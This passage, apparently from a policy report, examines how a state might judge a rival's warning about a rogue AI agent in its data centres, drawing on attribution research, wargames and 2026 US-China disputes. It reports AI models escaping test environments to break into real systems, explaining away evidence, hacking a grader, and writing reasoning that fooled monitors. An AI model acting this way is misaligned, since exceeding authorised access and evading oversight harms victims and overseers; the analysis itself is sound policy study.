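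In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups also initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. If that carries over to judgements of honesty, A's first message would matter a great deal. A bare demand followed two hours later by a fingerprint of the agent's files might persuade fewer people than the same two items sent together.

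The mix of advisers also matters. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, examines records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It reports that presidents were more likely to make conflictual choices as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after allowing for the president's own views. This evidence is historical rather than experimental, so the pattern may have arisen because presidents facing worse threats listened to more hawks. But the finding still makes it unwise to leave the decision to the officials who deal with A's spies every day.

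Haste probably makes suspicion worse. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts and a study of Ronald Reagan. They found that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. An official with an hour to answer A might refuse because of the time pressure alone, which gives B another reason to decide in advance what it would accept as proof.

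### From survey answers to a shutdown

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public, which may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. But a minister in B could also consult intelligence reports and engineers, and even a survey of ministers would leave those out.

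The stakes were also imaginary. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found that telling people a situation was hypothetical made no substantive difference to the results, but adding more detail about it weakened the effects. This suggests that a one-paragraph survey may exaggerate how much the name on a proposal would matter to officials who had a thick file on the incident. The experiments don't show how people behave when a wrong answer might shut down hospitals or let an agent escape, because no participant faced such a loss.

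A bigger difference is that B would first have to judge whether the warning was true, meaning whether an agent was in its data centres. People who rejected Gorbachev's peace plan were judging whether they would like its consequences, since a plan isn't true or false. B's officials could believe the warning even if they disliked everything about a shutdown. The subjects in these experiments also didn't have to decide whether to turn anything off.

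A closer experiment would give people the same warning about an AI agent, attributed to their own government, a rival government or a foreign company. Half the participants would also learn that their country's engineers had found the agent's files. The researchers would then ask separately whether the agent was in the data centres, who had put it there and whether to shut the data centres down.

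Some distrust of the rival would be reasonable even after the engineers' discovery, since the rival might have planted the agent. But still doubting that the agent was there, just because the rival had reported it first, would be much better evidence of bias than a low opinion of Gorbachev's arms plan.

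## Investigations and exercises: how doubt about the cause feeds suspicion

If State B's engineers found the agent's files, they would know that something was loose in the data centres, but not who or what had put it there. The answer would greatly affect how B treats State A, because A's warning is a favour to B if the agent escaped from a careless company, but part of an attack if A's operatives planted it.

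B has at least five causes to tell apart.

| Cause | What B might find | Why that could mislead B |
|---|---|---|
| B's own fault | A botched update shortly before the trouble, and no intruder | Saboteurs can make damage look like a malfunction, as Stuxnet's makers did |
| An AI out of control | Copies that nobody seems to have ordered | A state could build an agent that appears to have no owner |
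| A criminal | Missing money, a ransom demand or stolen computing time | Spies can pose as criminals |
| State A | Tools or servers that A's hackers have used before | Other hackers can copy the tools |
| A third state framing A | Clues that point to A but don't fit together | Genuine operations are often untidy too |

These causes can also combine. A might have sent an agent into B's networks to spy and then lost control of it. A's warning would be true, but A would be to blame for the emergency and would have good reason to hide where the agent came from.

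### How investigators work out who did it

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual process on three levels, rather than one that simply succeeds or fails. Technical investigators ask how the intruder got in and what the code did. Analysts then combine those findings with other information and develop competing explanations of the operation. Finally, leaders and senior analysts judge who was responsible and why.

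The technical traces include internet addresses and the fingerprints of known malicious files. Reused code can be a strong clue if few people have access to it. Researchers linked Stuxnet to a later spying program, Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available.

Investigators also study hackers' behaviour. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the hackers' servers stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, but hackers also make mistakes. The security company CrowdStrike used one hacker's online photo album to trace him to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

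Other intelligence can help identify an attacker when digital evidence is not enough. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into computers at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The digital traces at first overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs, which might show whether suspected buildings had new communications equipment. This helped investigators attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

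This is why Rid and Buchanan think that states with strong intelligence services are better at attribution than even very capable companies.

The last step, a political judgement, is usually the least certain. Code can show what an intruder copied, but it rarely reveals a motive. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators finding that a few Saudi Shia activists had attacked the national oil company. Prejudice might lead the investigators to assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not support it. An official in B who already distrusted A could likewise find one of A's tools and assume that A's leader had ordered its use. Rid and Buchanan suggest having a second team repeat the whole investigation when the stakes are high enough.

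B may not have time for that. Rid and Buchanan say that even the best teams struggle to analyse a well-executed operation quickly, and that political events may move faster than the investigation. Publishing evidence can help, as it did with Stuxnet, when several companies and institutes studied different parts of the code. But publishing the files of an agent that copies itself would risk creating more copies.

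The two sides could at least start from the same method, since Rid's page about the article lists a Chinese translation by a government-affiliated body in Beijing.

### Olympic Destroyer

The Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes a cyberattack that temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that the malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, also hit a French IT provider, a company that supplied software to ski resorts, and two hotels.

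Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* says that some people suspected Russia, whose team was banned over state-sponsored doping, while others blamed China or North Korea. Five days after the ceremony, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) found many leads in the code but no conclusive answer. It noted that the odd mix of similarities to other malware might itself be a sign of a false flag.

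The evidence against North Korea looked convincing. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that the program's data-erasing code closely resembled code from attacks the United States had blamed on North Korea. The program's "Rich header", a hidden block of data in many Windows programs that records the tools used to build them, was also identical to one in North Korean malware.

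Igor Soumenkov, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, noticed that the file's header listed out-of-date tools that could not have produced the program. Kaspersky concluded in a technical report on Securelist that somebody had deliberately copied the header from malware made by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Lazarus had also protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123".

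Kaspersky published this in March, a month after the attack, having cleared one suspect without identifying the culprit. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the ceremony, in a statement cited by *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Governments may know who did something long before they say so, and in this case American officials had anonymously blamed Russian military intelligence within weeks. But even a month is far too long for B, which would have to answer A's request that night.

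The case also shows that B should look for details that contradict the rest of the program. The forger gave himself away by copying one, and anyone with the file could check it, whatever they thought of a Russian company. A more careful forger might have used the old tools as well, so B can't assume that forgers usually slip up.

Exposing a forgery can also feed suspicion. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) observes that false flags can undermine confidence in what security researchers say. If B found that a third state had left A's tools in the data centres, a paranoid official might suggest that A had planted a clumsy forgery to get itself cleared.

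### What an AI agent changes

Most of these methods assume that people are running the operation. An AI agent wouldn't leave evidence such as lunch purchases or personal photos. If it acts without orders, there may be no messages from a headquarters to intercept.

An AI agent may run on rented machines. Rental records can help investigators, but if the agent had stolen a customer's credentials, the records would point to that customer. If the machines were in country A, that would be weak evidence that A's government was involved.

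Rid and Buchanan point out that some code is so widely used in break-ins that it hardly helps to identify the attacker. The same applies to AI models whose developers publish the weights. B's engineers might recognise a model from A, but anyone could have downloaded and run it.

Motive also becomes a poor guide to who is responsible. Investigators normally ask who would want to attack the victim, but an AI agent might enter a system just to reach something else, without anyone having chosen that system as a target.

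An AI agent sometimes leaves behind a written record of its reasoning, which human hackers rarely do. Whoever ran the agent usually holds that record, and it can be misleading.

B would also want to know how A knew about an incident inside B's own systems. Spying and sabotage are the obvious explanations, but there are less sinister ones. The agent might have attacked computers in A from addresses in B, or a company in A might have found the break-in while reading its own model's records. Something like the second happened several times in 2026.

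### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The companies test their models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve hidden information from fictional targets. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the test environments came from an outside company, Irregular, and were connected to the internet by mistake.

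Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It contacted the three victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

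While preparing records in August for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

Google's three incidents took place in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant companies in late July and that Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations. Its model, Gemini, stopped when it identified its targets as real companies. Meta had disclosed its own case in August, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. In that article, IBM's specialists described the models in these episodes as aggressively pursuing their assigned goals.

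| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic, in its own records |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | Anthropic, in its own records |
| Google | May 2026 | Apparently late July | Irregular notified the companies |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

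By then, it had rerun the models from different points in the records, changed the evidence they were given and examined their internal activity. It found that the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the internet was real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, kept taking harmful actions even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its written reasoning was persuasive enough that some of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the incident.

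Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they were doing, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents were therefore reckless tests rather than attempts to escape human control. The company was judging its own products, but its second report was more critical of them than the first. It also agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

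Anthropic had the records and the models, and still needed weeks to revise its account of why the break-ins happened. If the agent came from a company in A, B would have neither. B could ask for them, but it would then be relying on the country it suspected.

An outside investigator could easily have mistaken these incidents for a campaign. Within a few months, models from competing American companies had broken into real organisations, and nobody had announced that the attacks were accidents. Several of the incidents shared an innocent cause. Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems caused the Gemini incidents and those involving other companies' models. One of the victims of Anthropic's model was a security company that the model had not targeted or even identified.

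The incidents also give A a way to honestly explain how it knows. A developer may learn what happened inside a victim's systems before the victim does, because the developer's own model did it. But to give that explanation, A has to admit that the agent came from a company on its territory.

There is little evidence about how a foreign government would react, and the cases described here don't show what Beijing would say if it found an American model inside a Chinese company. Neither Anthropic's reports nor Sabin's account of the Google case names the victims or their countries. The clearest foreign victim in 2026 is still the Australian government health-data system that an OpenAI agent entered in June, and Australia is an ally of the United States. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing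 Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures disrupted American air travel, email and banking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed its longest nationwide ground stop since the September 2001 attacks. Microsoft's email service failed, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not use their accounts, and United Airlines delayed flights. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, adds that an internal NSA network for classified information also went down.

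*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that people online quickly blamed rogue AI agents. In a headline on its website, Fortune noted that the outages followed "China's AI espionage scandal" and asked whether there was a common answer. According to another headline, the FAA's telecoms problems had alarmed officials enough to send the White House situation room into action.

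Officials denied that the United States was under attack. On 17 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain it was not a cyberattack. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) reports that national security officials also ruled out Iran and other foreign entities and that Mullin called the cases "individually unrelated".

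The organisations gave different explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and the FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft blamed a months-old bug together with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. United said only that it had a technology problem.

Tangermann, citing the Washington Sun, reports that bank executives and NSA sources soon gave Congress a broader explanation, that hurried software updates had caused the outages. AI models had been finding serious security flaws so fast that organisations were trying to install many fixes at once, which some of their systems could not handle.

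This may well be right, but it doesn't fully explain every case. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that such cascading failures had happened for decades. The week was also less unusual than it felt. The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

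If the same failures had hit B in the week that A tightened its chip controls, and A had then asked B to turn off three data centres, B's officials would have found it hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. Yet the American outages did not require sabotage. Security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

If the account given to Congress is correct, the case also resembles a shutdown request, because organisations received true warnings about their software, acted on them in a hurry and damaged their own services. If something similar happened in B, a suspicious official could conclude that the warning was meant to cause the damage. The better conclusion is that B should test how its data centres shut down and restart before it has to shut them down in an emergency.

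### RAND's robot insurgency

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run a game that posed something close to B's problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior American officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

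In the first half of each session, participants faced a huge cyberattack that had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told them who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

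The responses that participants wanted in the first half depended heavily on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

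The participants thought they had to choose between mobilising the United States against China and asking China for close cooperation, because they could hardly do both. A wrong first guess about the cause could therefore undermine the right response. If B responded to an escaped agent by putting its forces on alert against A, A would have reason to fear an attack and might stop sharing what it knew.

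Fear of further attacks also pushed participants towards more aggressive responses. They wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, as B would if it feared that A might exploit a shutdown.

However, some steps made sense whoever was responsible. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Similarly, B could cut a suspect data centre's network links without first deciding whether A is honest, since that would also hamper a criminal or one of A's saboteurs.

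Even a willing government might struggle to carry out a bigger shutdown. In every session, participants doubted that the United States could coordinate one, and they did not know which systems they could turn off separately. They wanted plans and arrangements with companies made in advance. They also wanted a back channel to China for use if an AI went rogue. Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel more than a year later.

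The game is better evidence of what Americans would want than of how China would respond, because everyone was advising the American president and nobody played a Chinese government deciding whether to trust the Americans. The organisers also removed doubt about the cause halfway through by telling participants what it was. In a harder version, China would deliver that news, and some of the evidence would be missing.

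### Blaming the usual suspect

Uncertainty about the culprit can encourage attacks and confuse the response. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. After an attack, the defender gets an unreliable clue about who did it. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party, so it has to combine the clue with what it already believes about each suspect.

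They found that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less. The others then have less to fear and become more aggressive too.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, only A and a third state, C, ever attack B. B's investigators get a clue that points to the real attacker 80 per cent of the time, and B retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. If A and C each launch 50 attacks, the clue points to C after 40 of C's attacks and 10 of A's. When the clue points to C, B can be 80 per cent sure that C is guilty, so it retaliates.

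Now suppose A launches 90 attacks and C launches 10. The clue points to C after 8 of C's attacks and 18 of A's, so C is guilty in only 8 of those 26 cases, or 31 per cent, and B no longer retaliates against C. After C's other two attacks, the clue wrongly points to A, and B retaliates against A because it is 97 per cent sure that A is guilty.

C used to face punishment for most of its attacks and now faces none. If A kept launching 90 attacks, C could increase its own from 10 to 67 before a clue pointing to C would again be enough for B to act.

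Wolitzky draws the same lesson for the United States in Central Chronicle's *Deterrence With Imperfect Attribution*. He says that if Americans always blame Russia and China first, they give North Korea and Iran impunity.

In the running example, C might plant an agent in B's data centres because it expects B to blame A. If A was already notorious for hacking B, C wouldn't have to leave false clues, and B would doubt A's report of what C had done. A's honest warning could make B more suspicious, because B would see that A knew about the agent.

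Better investigation doesn't always solve this. Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or seeks too much certainty. One likely reason is that a defender who expects conclusive proof may stop acting on evidence that used to be good enough. Committing to a retaliation plan in advance helps, but the plan should not necessarily promise more retaliation after every clue.

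*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three scholars, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. That would suit B, provided it remembers that it can show restraint towards A and still stop the agent.

The model is less useful if the agent really is acting without orders. It assumes that attackers weigh the risk of punishment, and B can't deter a runaway agent by threatening A. The threat of punishment might deter the people who build and test such agents from being careless, but only if investigators can trace the agent back to them.

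## Public statements: how Beijing and Washington have read AI warnings

Governments rarely explain in public how they decide whom to blame or believe, but in September 2026 American and Chinese officials, newspapers and AI companies argued openly over whether warnings about dangerous AI were sincere. The dispute was about whether to slow down AI development and who would fall behind as a result, and nobody was being asked to switch off a data centre. Even so, officials in State B would probably remember the same arguments when State A's message arrived.

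| Date | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Security agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models | |
| 9 September | | The commerce ministry rejects the accusation |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | |
| 13 September | President Trump dismisses calls to slow down | A state newspaper attacks the essay, and the minister of state security publishes his own list of AI dangers |
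| 14 September | | The foreign ministry criticises "fearmongering" |

### A warning with conditions attached

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

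He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

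Amodei also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. But he also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

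These positions are more compatible than they seem. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Wildeford and Delaney's estimate, mentioned earlier, put China about six months behind up to 2025. If that still held and China continued at full speed, American companies could slow down by only about six months before losing their lead. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In a policy paper in May, Anthropic had argued that stricter export controls and action against copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, almost exactly the time he wanted.

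In Amodei's plan, holding China back gives American companies time to be careful. An official in Beijing would see a plan in which China stays behind no matter what it does. If it refuses to cooperate, chip controls slow it down, and if it agrees, it may have to accept a pace that preserves the American lead.

### What Beijing said

The state-run Global Times responded the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's claim that the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance.

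Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was milder when asked about the essay on Monday. He told reporters that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. He criticised how Amodei had made his case but did not claim that AI agents were harmless.

Chinese experts quoted in a Global Times report, which People's Daily Online reprinted, also suspected a commercial motive. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said technology companies gain by making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic assets and investors value them more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

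Many Americans also suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and the Associated Press noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Chinese hostility alone therefore can't explain this suspicion. The warning could still be true even if the suspicion is correct, since a company can profit from a real danger.

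Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators is some evidence of sincerity. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning without it. But the promise would do little to reassure Beijing, because it gives China nothing and doesn't reduce the American lead. To convince Beijing, Anthropic would have to offer something that Amodei wanted to keep from China, such as chips.

### The minister's own list

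On the same Sunday as the editorial, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. Chen's article did not mention the American calls to slow down, and there was no sign that the timing was coordinated.

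The minister listed six dangers:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
3. Foreign spies can use it to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign AI products.
4. Countries that are ahead use "national security" as a reason to restrict technology and set up monopolies.
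5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain society and the law.
6. AI is changing how armies fight.

The minister clearly takes some American AI very seriously. The Chinese text cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a new phase in which attack and defense are automated. It also warns that outsiders can remotely take over the permissions of popular open-source agents. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning of them.

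*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes Beijing as warning about AI while dismissing the American proposal. That is accurate, but the two sides were worried about different things. Amodei feared AI agents that nobody controls. Most of the minister's list concerns people using AI against China, and none of its six headings is about an AI escaping from its makers, as one would expect from a ministry whose job is to catch spies. If the ministry received an American warning about a runaway agent, its officers might well believe that something was in the data centres but assume that a foreign government had put it there.

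The fourth AI danger that China's chief of counterintelligence lists is security claims by technologically advanced rivals, which more or less describes a pretext. An American shutdown request would therefore look like an example of what he had already warned about.

The minister opens his article by treating AI as a strategic industry and calling for a nationwide effort to advance it, with security as the baseline, so he wasn't arguing for a slower pace either (English translation in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). A 72-hour outage at three large data centres would interrupt a national priority.

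Other Chinese commentary did accept the danger of losing control of AI. The Global Times editorial itself argued that shutting China out would raise that risk worldwide. A day later, Chen Qingrui's report for the same newspaper listed Anthropic's four break-ins and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The report concluded that advanced AI was starting to act outside the limits its developers intended.

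The newspaper had thus accepted American companies' admissions about their own models while rejecting an American plan based partly on the same kind of incident. This distinction is sensible, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, whereas the plan would have slowed China down. The admissions also suited the newspaper's interest in reporting American failures.

### Can Washington restrict China and ask for its help?

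Lizzi Lee, who studies Chinese policy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokehold. She said an obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also limiting China's access to computing power.

Her question is also a practical one, because chip controls leave China with less computing capacity for safety research, for searching for a hidden agent, and for running duplicate systems while the main ones are off. The controls also give China a reason to hide the capacity it has, which makes inspection harder.

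Hostile language may itself make cooperation harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a freelance policy adviser, argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The writer admits that the study covered the public, not the leaders who would decide.

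In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the Americans gained an overwhelming lead, and why anyone should assume the Americans would still control AI powerful enough to give them that lead. Under MAIM, discussed earlier, China might respond with sabotage.

Export restrictions don't necessarily prevent agreements between rivals. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties with it. Anthropic supported efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and its paper in May argued that a large lead would help those efforts. A rival that can't expect to win soon might be more willing to talk.

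The paper's call for dialogue doesn't seem to have impressed Chinese readers. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down "rather than advocating dialogue". Anthropic had advocated both, but Chinese readers are unlikely to give a company much credit for wanting to talk when they have just learned that it wants to hold back their country.

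The two governments agreed on their incident channel less than two weeks after the foreign ministry's criticism, so restrictions and talks can evidently coexist. But the channel requires little of either side. The more China would have to give up to meet an American request, the more its officials would have to rely on American good intentions, and the more reason the chip controls would give them to refuse.

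### Acts that supply a motive

Chinese officials can also judge what Washington wants by what it does. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, describes a June 2026 order in which the US government, citing national security, demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everybody.

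In this case, a government did get AI models switched off quickly, although it was dealing with one of its own companies. The outage was much wider than the order because the company couldn't separate the users the government was worried about from the rest.

Wang and Zhang compare the order to Cold War tactics. Foreign governments would certainly learn from it not to depend on American models. But the order is weak evidence of a plot against China, because American companies already restricted access by region. The people newly harmed would mainly have been foreigners in other countries, including America's allies.

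The dispute over distillation concerns China more directly. In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a great many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. This is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling U.S. companies' models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate but objected to the methods, which included using networks of go-betweens called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions and hide who was querying the models. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns,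 a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was a common practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". It also offered constructive talks on AI.

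Xinhua's account of the reply doesn't address the transfer stations. If everybody distils, that may excuse the training method, but it doesn't explain why a customer would disguise itself. The advisory, however, contains an error that a hostile reader could easily use against it. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek was copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. The agencies may just have got the dates wrong, but State A should check such details before sending a warning to someone looking for reasons to reject it.

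The advisory also raises competitive concerns alongside security ones. It cites a threat to American technological leadership and recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. American companies are entitled to protect their products, but Chinese officials now know that American security agencies recommend secretly giving suspected Chinese developers worse answers. Those same agencies might well supply the evidence for a shutdown request.

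The chip limits that Washington announced in November 2026 provide perhaps the clearest motive. Because they also cover rented chips in overseas data centres, they would make a shutdown more disruptive for China. If China turned off three sites at home, it might hope to move urgent work to rented machines abroad, but the limits would leave fewer of them available.

### How reasonable was Beijing's suspicion?

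Beijing's doubts about motive are clearly reasonable, since Amodei said he wanted to widen the American lead and Washington was restricting chips. The Global Times had less basis for calling this the *true* agenda, which implied that the safety argument was only a disguise. The essay is also consistent with Amodei sincerely believing that AI agents are dangerous and that a Chinese lead would be too.

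Many Chinese readers seem to find it hard to take American statements about AI at face value. Zhang (2026) recounts a conversation in Seoul, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, with a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She explained that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks democracies should lead in a technology this powerful. The man found this almost too simple to believe and asked whether there was nothing else. Zhang argues that political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and polls carefully but look for a coordinated plot against China, so they miss how sincere many Americans are and how much they quarrel among themselves.

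If she is right, these analysts misjudge Amodei's sincerity but not the consequences for China. Someone who honestly thinks a Chinese lead would endanger the world has good reason to slow China down. This resembles the mixed case in the running example. A sincere official in A might ask for a longer shutdown than necessary and believe the extra time made the world safer.

Zhang is more worried about Chinese engineers, who used to feel they had much in common with American engineers. In a post that spread widely in September, a DeepSeek researcher wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Commenters are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, but the trend matters because B would depend on its engineers to search the data centres and report honestly what they found.

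Chinese developers could settle part of the argument without trusting any American by testing whether their own capable agents ignore limits, attack the wrong targets or cheat when graded. If careful Chinese tests found this behaviour and officials still called the danger an American invention, their suspicion would be paranoid. The minister's plan for a monitoring platform suggests that officials at least want to check for the danger.

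### Washington's suspicions

In 2026, some Americans made a similar accusation against China, claiming that it was behind the opposition to new data centres in the United States. The motive is plausible, since a country that is behind in computing would benefit if its rival built fewer data centres. There was evidence that foreign accounts had joined the argument online, but reporting found little sign that they had caused the protests.

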